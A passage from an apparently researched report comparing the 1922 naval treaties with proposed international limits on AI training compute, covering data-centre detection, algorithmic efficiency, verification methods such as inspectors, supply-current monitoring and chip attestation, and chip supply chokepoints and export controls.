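Satellites can photograph a large AI data centre as easily as an attaché could photograph a battleship under construction. But visitors to Armstrong Whitworth's shipyard in 1925 could see that it was building a battleship, whereas a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

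### Data centres, power and chips

AI chips use so much electricity that analysts rank data centres by power. The largest operating site in the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The next largest sites are Colossus 2, with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, with 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

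Epoch AI tracks AI data centres without spies or inspectors. It learns of sites from company announcements, news reports and building permits, studies them in satellite images, and estimates their power from the cooling equipment or, more reliably, from the number and type of chips. About 80 per cent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. US naval intelligence was less accurate about the *Yamato* in 1942, estimating the ship's weight at little more than half the real figure. But most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States, where companies like to publicise their projects, and it would have less evidence about sites that a government built in secret.

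The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is less than half the time Britain needed to build the *Nelson*, but still long enough for satellites to photograph the construction many times. A training run at a finished site takes only weeks or months, and it can start without any change outside the building.

Chip purchases also leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of sites, which covers only large ones, accounts for about 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a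 million unaccounted for.

Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
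| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their limit of 10,000 chips is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

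### What stays hidden

Even at a known site, outsiders cannot tell what the chips are doing. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 41,000 chips for ten weeks if each delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the run would use about 4 per cent of the power available at New Carlisle. The rest of the site could be serving customers, and its total power use would look much the same without the run.

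Outsiders may not see a new AI model even after it is finished. A navy had to send a battleship to sea to get much use from it, but a developer can keep a model on its own servers and use it only for its own research. For this reason, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, deals mainly with training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

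Copies of a model's weights are even harder to monitor. In 1922 each navy could confirm that its rivals had scrapped the ships on their lists. A developer can show an inspector that it has deleted a file, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Even if inspectors counted every chip in a country, they would not know which models it had.

Better algorithms may be the hardest to observe, because a few people with a modest number of chips can start developing a new method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. A determined intelligence agency could follow many of the companies' technical staff, but it could miss a small team working on an unfamiliar approach.

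### How better methods erode a compute limit

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a compute limit weakens. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations in two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24. A limit set at 10^26 to prevent that capability would then permit training runs 9 or 36 times as large as the capability requires.

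The run also becomes easier to hide over time. Today it needs about 41,000 chips to finish in ten weeks. The last column of the table shows how long it would be before 10,000 chips were enough, at which point the run would fit into a site near the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed after two years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
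|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | 4.2 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,600 | 1.3 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 0.8 |

These figures assume the developer is in a hurry. A developer willing to wait nine and a half months could do the run on 10,000 chips today.

Published estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. The table converts estimates originally given as halving times into yearly gains.

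| What the estimate measures | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Compute to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Price of running an open-weight model of fixed ability, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.54 to 6.75 |
| Price of a fixed capability, with no such allowance | None given | 9 to 900 |

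The last row is a poor guide to how fast a training limit would erode. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, companies compete, and developers use extra training compute to make models cheaper to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year for efficiency gains, which is close to the first row.

The estimates are less independent than they look. The first row, the threefold gain in the MIRI draft and a figure of 2.83 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) all come from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. Direct measurements of progress also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much more capable models became each year on a fixed training budget, and its results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

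*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to think a ceiling on training compute would erode more slowly than threefold a year. Some improvements in method help mainly in large runs, and training compute grew about fourfold a year over the period in which researchers measured these gains. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from the growth in compute. If so, a cheater confined to small runs would gain less from new methods than the usual estimates imply.

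Averages can also mislead because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The naval powers kept the same 35,000-ton limit on battleships from 1922 to 1938, but a compute limit would probably need revising every year or so, and sometimes at short notice.

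Two other trends make training compute a weaker measure. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, so its capabilities can grow without a new training run. They are also getting better at distributed training, which splits one run among chips at several sites. Each site might then look too small to matter, and inspectors would have to add up the computing done across different companies or countries.

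### How much detection would a ceiling need?

The deal condition that Coe and Vaynman derived, which battleships met easily, can show roughly how much harder a ceiling on AI would be to sustain. As before, a government will keep a deal without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

Suppose a forbidden training project has a 0.3 chance of success in each period (λ), against 0.05 for the battleship. Unilateral monitoring has only a 0.05 chance of exposing an attempt that has not yet succeeded (τ), and success is worth 10 to the cheater (G) instead of 3. The other values stay as they were for battleships, with δ at 0.95, S at 4 and k at 0.1. Then:

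- what the cheater risks is 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.27
- the temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.75

The deal fails. About 90 per cent of the time, a government that kept trying would succeed before its rival detected the attempt. The deal would hold again only if τ rose to about 0.61.

No one has measured any of these values for AI, and some matter a great deal. If the two sides gained less than about 2.9 from a deal (S), even certain detection would not be enough to sustain it. Lowering G can help as much as changing τ. With detection still at 0.05, the deal would hold if G fell from 10 to about 4.8. G might well fall if leaders came to think that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called this a difference from nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage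 over rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general but argues that states could control superintelligence without finding an ideal balance between transparency and security.

A warning agreement would also lower G, because a cheating government would gain secrecy but not a capability that others had given up. But both sides would also gain less from the deal. If G and S both fell by half, the probability of detection would still have to reach 0.57. A warning agreement is easier to sustain only if it reduces the temptation to cheat by a larger proportion than the benefits of complying.

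### What the MIRI agreement would require

Governments would probably need cooperative monitoring to raise detection that far. The MIRI draft shows how much monitoring a strict ceiling might require. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it began. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

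Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would submit a register of these chips with their locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

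Scher and colleagues cite the ship inventories in the 1922 treaty as a precedent for the register of AI chips. Those inventories named 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep, and every navy already knew about them. The register would have to cover millions of chips, including smuggled ones. The draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The rule about 16 chips would also cover clusters much too small for satellites to find. According to the draft, sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, sites with 1,000 are uncertain, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For the small ones, the draft relies on compulsory reporting, sales records, police work and whistleblowers. Those methods could work for a government searching its own territory in good faith, but they offer less assurance to a foreign government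 that suspects the search is a sham. To reduce that suspicion, the draft lets foreign inspectors observe the search and demand access to suspicious sites through "challenge inspections".

At declared sites, the draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and rerunning part of a declared job to check that the results match. If these measures could not show that the chips were complying, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because its limits would last only a few years if algorithms kept improving threefold each year. Scher described verifying compliance with that research ban as a weak point of the plan.

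### Tested methods and paper designs

MIRI's methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding large sites by satellite | Private researchers already do it |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Long used in nuclear and missile treaties, but not yet in an AI treaty |
| Measuring the current a chip draws | Laboratory tests |
| Attestation by the chip | On sale for cloud security, but not proven against a state that holds the chip |
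| Recording a cluster's network traffic | Design |
| Rerunning part of a declared job | Early research |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips to prevent large training runs | Early research |
| International chip register | Design, although researchers can already name the owners of most chips |

On-site inspection has a long record in arms control. Under the missile treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, so an agreement that began with the United States and China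 would probably use American and Chinese inspectors. For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor chip exports and the use of power and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

They also see problems that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates did not face. Those inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Methods for inspecting AI would go out of date within 6 to 24 months. Governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector, so unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. An automatic trigger would be especially useful if the suspect were itself one of the two leading powers.

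A trained model can leave a data centre through a cable, whereas a missile could leave its factory only on a large truck. Guards at the gate would therefore be of little use, and monitors would have to learn something about the computation itself. The most direct evidence that they could comes from an experiment reported in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work so that it would flag anything that looked different.

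The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two other experiments in 2026, classifiers distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises they had not been trained on.

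Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at the rate seen in the experiment, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. That rate is uncertain, however, because it rests on a single alarm. A real training run would also set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated ones. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator contaminated that recording, the monitor could miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips, which a government would have to grant.

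Verification by attestation could require fewer visits. A chip with this feature uses a secret key, installed at the factory, to sign a report of the software it is running. Nvidia already offers this on the H100, mainly to reassure customers who rent chips in the cloud. Protecting against a state that owned the chips would be much harder, because it could take them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the gap between today's attestation and what a treaty would need substantial but narrowing. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could withstand such tampering to take two to five years to develop, with more time needed to install them.

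*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, using a device that both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

Most of this work pays more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten found when they compared eight proposals. They expect monitoring at declared sites to be manageable, because inspectors who are unsure can always have the power cut off. They think that as the compute needed for a violation fell, the search for hidden sites would fail before monitoring at declared sites did. A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught, so near-perfect monitoring at declared sites would not raise τ to 0.61 if a hidden site still had only a 0.05 chance of being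 found.

### Daley's three warnings

Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) starts with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each figure was also a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

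Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies the lesson to a warning agreement between the United States and China. He assumes that both governments want such an agreement, which he finds plausible only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to reveal its plans.

He first warns that evidence of compliance also contains secrets, as in Coe and Vaynman's account of inspections. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites work for the military, and how a leading developer organises its training.

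Daley also warns about the use of AI to analyse what monitors collect. Routine reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and power data. A government also has to consider what future systems could extract from the same data, so it may withhold information that would be harmless today.

Daley's third warning, taken from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that no instrument can settle how much verification is enough. A country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how small a secret AI run monitors must be able to find, and how quickly. Some objections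 would expose real faults, and others would be attempts to kill the agreement.

The three problems make one another worse. A government afraid of spying limits what monitors can see, and the remaining doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The interwar talks on armies and air forces fell into this cycle, but the naval treaties mostly avoided it because they needed no inspectors.

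### Daley's remedies

Daley proposes three ways to slow the cycle, though he doubts that anything could stop it. Under one, which he calls filterability, monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the monitored side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. This is a practical version of Coe and Vaynman's result that some deal is always possible if inspections expose nothing except cheating. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls the claim that this would work against a state conjecture.

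He would also have experts test the doubts. Before a dispute arose, both sides would agree on which methods of cheating to examine, and independent teams would estimate how likely each method was to succeed. Sensitive details would go only to a panel that both governments trusted. An opponent could still exaggerate a risk, but would have to argue against a published range of uncertainty.

Finally, Daley wants the two countries to test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. As a precedent, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests, many of which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter cycles, because even during a two-year programme, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for the relevant runs to a ninth.

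Speed also matters once an agreement is in force. Daley points out that discovering a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and agreed penalties that start small. He still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

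As methods improve, either kind of agreement would have to apply to smaller runs. Each lowering of a ceiling would forbid work that had been legal, and the companies affected would resist. A warning agreement would require more companies to declare their runs but would let them carry on training. In both cases monitors would have to look for smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.

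## Control of scarce inputs: armour, heavy guns and shipyards against advanced chips

Only a few factories in the world can make AI chips, so monitors who cannot find every site where the chips are running could instead count them as they leave the factory. Capital ships also depended on products that few works could supply, chiefly thick armour and heavy guns, but in 1922 each of the main naval powers had its own works. In 2026 the best AI chips come from a chain of companies in the United States and a few friendly countries, and China is still trying to build its own.

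### What a chokepoint is good for

A chokepoint is a stage of production that only a few suppliers can perform and that no one else can soon take over. A government that controls one can deny the product to a rival, or to a country outside an agreement. It can do this without anyone's consent, but only until the other country has its own supplier.

The parties to an agreement can also use a chokepoint for counting. If every battleship needs armour from one of a few works, monitors can watch those works and estimate how many ships a country could be building. This works even if each side has its own factories, as long as the other can learn what they produce.

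Chokepoints can also delay a return to building after a treaty ends. If specialised plants close while the treaty is in force, a government that leaves it must reopen them before it can build much, which gives the other parties time to respond.

### Armour, guns and slips in 1921

The side armour of the largest ships was about 14 inches thick. To make a plate, a steelworks cast a huge ingot of alloy steel, pressed it flat and heated it for weeks with carbon against one face. It then reheated that face and quenched it with water. This made the face hard enough to break up a shell while leaving the back tough enough not to crack.

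A 16-inch gun weighed more than 100 tons. Guns this size sat in a mounting, a revolving structure that aimed and loaded them. A mounting for three weighed well over 1,000 tons. Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, a volume of Britain's official history of the Second World War, notes that a heavy mounting often took much longer to make than the ship's hull.

The hull needed a slip of the right length and strength. When the Admiralty discussed four new battlecruisers with the big armament firms in 1920, Vickers had no slip that could take them, according to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*.

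| Input | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick armour | Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Beardmore | Bethlehem, Midvale, Carnegie | The navy's arsenal at Kure |
| Heavy guns | Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth, Beardmore, the Royal Arsenal at Woolwich | The Naval Gun Factory in Washington, Bethlehem, Midvale | Kure, Japan Steel Works at Muroran |
| Slips for capital ships | Armstrong Whitworth, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Fairfield, Beardmore, Swan Hunter | Newport News, New York Shipbuilding, Bethlehem, several navy yards | Navy yards at Kure and Yokosuka, Mitsubishi at Nagasaki, Kawasaki at Kobe |

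The three American armour firms had used their position to charge high prices. *Origins*, a history of the government's own armour plant, recounts how the government decided to build it after pricing scandals in the 1890s and two decades of quarrels. Even a country with its own industry could depend on a few suppliers, but its government could threaten or replace them.

Japan had become nearly self-sufficient only recently. It ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers and built the sister ships at home, but about 30 per cent of the materials in one of them, the *Haruna*, finished in 1915, reportedly came from abroad (U.S. Naval Institute, 1951). In 1896 the government authorised a state ironworks, which by 1920 supplied most of the steel for Japanese shipbuilding. A company partly financed by British shipbuilders supplied some of the rest. Kure had acquired gun and armour factories.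 Japan Steel Works was founded in 1907 mainly to make gun barrels for the navy, according to Asia Sentinel's *One Steel Mill Holds Key to the Nuclear Revival* (2008). British firms helped Japan through the whole process, which took about 25 years.

Warship-building capacity took years to create because the machinery and skills had few other uses. Peebles (1986) found in *Warship Building on the Clyde* that only a minority of shipbuilders made warships in peacetime, and that by 1914 those firms had spent heavily on special facilities. In 1922 a director of John Brown wrote that the company had needed years to train its armour workers and could not use the plant for anything else.

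### How far British capacity shrank

Britain's five armour firms had been able to make more than 60,000 tons a year. According to Hornby, the Admiralty subsidised three firms during the building holiday to keep 18,000 tons of that capacity. A 35,000-ton battleship of the late 1930s carried roughly 12,000 tons of armour, so the number of such ships Britain could armour each year fell from about five to one and a half.

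Actual production fell much further. Cammell Laird's chairman said in 1929 that his armour shops had once seemed empty when they handled less than 6,000 tons a year, and now handled perhaps a couple of hundred. John Brown received orders for 9,700 tons in October 1921, enough for two years' work, but lost them within weeks. Its chairman reported in 1930 that the Admiralty had ordered less than 50 tons of armour the year before.

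Gun-making shrank too. The Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy guns and mountings, closed soon after the war. Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth merged their armament businesses in 1927, and the Admiralty gave the new company a monopoly on heavy mountings so that it would keep the plant needed to make them.

The naval treaty caused only part of this decline. Orders had already collapsed after the war, and John Brown told its shareholders in 1920 that it had no further use for its armour department. The battlecruiser orders of 1921 would have revived the industry for a while. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* also attributes part of the decline to company boards that kept waiting for the pre-war trade to return.

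The government was slow to pay for idle plant. A minister told Parliament in July 1923 that some works would stand idle without any grant to maintain them (Hansard, 1923). In 1925 the Admiralty agreed to buy armour only from the existing makers, who promised in return to keep their plant and skilled staff. Four makers received subsidies totalling about £262,000 that year. In Hansard (1926), an opposition member claimed that one of Britain's five armour plants could make all the armour its cruisers would need until 1931, and the First Lord of the Admiralty replied that he had taken steps to preserve the plants. Yet in Hansard (1927), the same First Lord said that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered, at a reasonable rate for such small quantities. He may have meant that the price of each small order now included the subsidy.

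### What the decline did after 1936

When Britain rearmed, it needed almost 60,000 tons of armour a year by 1939, but its works could not deliver even the 18,000 tons that the subsidy was supposed to have preserved. Heavy mountings took three years to make, and Britain had half the capacity it needed. Hornby writes that in heavy guns "the art of manufacture had almost been lost". *Planning and Profits* (2018) identifies large guns and armour as severe bottlenecks by 1937. In 1938 the Admiralty ordered armour from Czechoslovakia, which Germany occupied the following March.

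According to Navy General Board, the time needed to make heavy guns was the main practical limit on adding battleships to the programme of 1936 and 1937. Britain later built the battleship *Vanguard* around four old 15-inch mountings it had kept in store.

Some of the delay in building British warships came from limits on industry, and some from the government's choices about money and priorities. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter from the British official history, reports that in 1936 the government agreed to complete within three years every warship that industry could build in that time without emergency measures or disruption to ordinary trade. The chapter argues that ministers would have overridden the industrial limits if they had thought war was close.

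Whether such a delay strengthens a treaty depends on which party it slows. Britain was the least likely of the three main powers to start a race, so the loss of its factories reassured its rivals but did not restrain Japan, which left the treaty system. *Hibernation*, from the same history as *Origins*, reports that the American government's armour plant lay mostly idle for seventeen years. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, with bigger guns than any earlier ship, within a year of the treaty limits expiring.

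Scarce inputs helped somewhat with counting, though slips were better to count than factories. There were few large slips, so attachés had a short list of places to watch. British politicians discussed Britain's armour plants in public, but the armour and gun works at Kure belonged to the Japanese navy, and the Americans did not learn the true size of the *Yamato*'s guns from them.

None of the main parties could deny another armour or guns, so none could block the others from building warships. But the United States supplied most of Japan's oil and much of its scrap iron. It stopped the scrap in 1940 and the oil in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. This happened after the treaties had lapsed and during Japan's war in China, so it is not a test of arms control, but it shows how dangerous it can be to cut off supplies that a country cannot replace.

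### The chip supply chain

It takes several companies to make an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run large models. One company designs the chip, and another prints the design onto silicon in a factory called a fab. The printing machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer circuits. A third company supplies high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The shares in the table are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

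| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of them |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | TSMC about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix more than half, the others about a fifth each |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia and AMD (United States), with Google and Amazon designing chips mostly for their own data centres | Nvidia at least 80% of sales to outside customers |

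Lithography is the hardest stage to replace. The machine makes light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and guides the light with mirrors that only one German company makes to the required accuracy. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. Chip design is a much weaker chokepoint, since several companies can do it, including Huawei in China. But most rival designers also rely on TSMC to make their chips.

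Ferguson lists the number of advanced fabs and lithography machines among the limits on the AI race, along with electricity, engineers and capital. He notes that regulation is not among them for the United States.

### American controls on chips

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, extended the rules in 2023, and added high-bandwidth memory in 2024. President Biden's last rule, in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration repealed it that May.

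In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would license exports to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) lists three conditions: sales to China cannot exceed half of sales to American customers, the American government takes 25 per cent of the price, and sellers must check that the buyer is not military. The first condition means that China could receive at most one of every three chips sold in the two countries. No chips had changed hands under the policy by late February 2026. China had approved some imports, on conditions that protected its push for self-reliance.

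Washington has loosened some controls and tightened others. Lau and colleagues describe an interim Commerce Department rule that tightened controls in response to Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad.

Brookings supports the looser policy, by an argument with three premises:

1. A strict blockade makes sense if superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, because a short delay could then give the United States a permanent lead.
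2. AI progress has slowed, so superintelligence does not look close.
3. Meanwhile a blockade costs American companies the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese competitors.

Later events weakened the second premise. Two months after Brookings published the commentary, new closed models made large jumps in hacking ability, and the best models of that spring scored well above those of the previous summer. The third premise does not depend on the second. Brookings reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, produced its GLM-5 model using only domestic chips. A government could accept that drawback in order to slow China down, but it would then have to ask how much China is actually slowed.

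### What China can make

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It makes advanced chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were higher. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. That output would equal about 3 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

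Even the lower figure is large compared with a single training run. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example needed about 41,000 Nvidia chips for ten weeks. A 910C has roughly 80 per cent of the computing power of one of those chips, so about 52,000 would be enough if they ran as efficiently. Kessler's 200,000 could do nearly four such runs at once. In practice, Chinese developers find Huawei's chips harder to use, and they need most of their computing for experiments and customers. Denial therefore cannot stop China from training a model of that size, but it does limit how many large runs China can do and how quickly it can move to bigger ones.

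China is working on every stage of the chain. The memory company CXMT is trying to make high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by 2025, though it had not yet produced working chips. Japan's 25 years are a poor guide to how long China will need. China is far richer than Japan was and already has a large chip industry, but nobody is selling it EUV machines, the most important equipment it needs.

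### Does one-sided control help an agreement?

Control of advanced chips helps a great deal in stopping other countries from catching up. A ceiling agreed by only two states would probably last only a few years unless the strongest followers joined or could not get chips. The naval powers promised not to build oversized ships for outsiders, but an outsider with its own steelworks and yards could build its own. No country outside the present supply chain can make leading AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cut off chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and offer those that joined access to AI infrastructure for permitted work.

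The same draft relies on there being few chip factories, which makes it possible to count new chips before smugglers can divert them. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes, and American and allied governments could require it to report the number. This is much better than anything the naval powers had, but it would not cover Chinese fabs. Satellite images can show that SMIC has a fab but not how many working accelerators it produces, so China would have to declare its output and admit inspectors to check it.

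Control of chips is as likely to hinder an agreement between the United States and China as to help it. A government that can slow its rival without a treaty has less reason to sign one, and Dodge and Hochberg recommend slowing the rival without one. Chinese leaders would be promising restraint to a government that could still tighten the supply of chips afterwards. They might also see a demand for a register of Chinese chips as an attempt to find gaps in the export controls.

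The United States could instead offer to sell China more chips in return for monitoring. It had no equivalent concession to offer in 1922. The two governments have already made a similar trade. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks each side had suspended some of its controls for a year. But chips are awkward to trade for continued compliance, because the buyer keeps them if the deal collapses. The seller could deliver them in stages or add a device that lets it switch them off, though China would have good reason to refuse such a device.

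The offer also loses value as China's chips improve. If Chinese leaders expect to be self-sufficient in a few years, they may prefer to negotiate then, while an American government that wanted a deal would do better to seek one now. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that the bottlenecks will loosen. Once they did, the two countries would be in roughly the position of the naval powers, each with its own suppliers and neither able to cut off the other's supply. The naval powers still reached an agreement in 1922, but monitoring at chip factories would have to be mutual.

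### Chips already sold and chips with other uses

Controlling the factories does not restrict chips that have already left them. Even by the MIRI draft's lowest estimate, smugglers have taken enough Nvidia H100s into China to do two of the ten-week runs at once, if one developer could gather them. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more each year.

A chip manufacturer can also know how many chips it is making without knowing who will use them. In 2024 TSMC learned that a chip it had made for another company had ended up in a Huawei AI processor.

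Only navies bought 16-inch gun mountings, so an order for one was evidence of a battleship. An order for 100,000 AI chips could come from a cloud company with ordinary customers, and the same chips could later train a forbidden model. Counting the chips gives an upper limit on what a country could train, but monitors still have to look inside the data centres to learn what it is training.

Commercial demand for chips would also remove the delay in rearming that followed the naval holiday. British armour works decayed because they had no other buyers for armour when the navy stopped ordering it. Under an AI ceiling, companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, so the fabs would stay busy and keep improving. A government that left the agreement would already have the chips for a larger training run in its data centres. To recreate the naval delay, the parties would have to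 limit chip production as well as the use of chips in training. A warning agreement could work without that delay and would need access to the factories only to count chips.

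## Civilian uses and the cost of restraint

Only navies wanted battleships, so the governments of 1922 could give theirs up without taking anything from civilians. AI has hundreds of millions of civilian users. Limiting a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications, raises two separate problems. Monitors may be unable to tell forbidden activity from permitted activity, and the limit may deprive civilians of something useful even if everyone obeys it.

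Limits on AI training tend to be harder to monitor when they spare civilian uses. A ban on training models for cyberattacks would affect few civilian uses, but monitors would have to judge what each model was for. A ban on all training above a certain size would not require that judgment, but it would prevent more civilian uses.

### Distinguishability and integration

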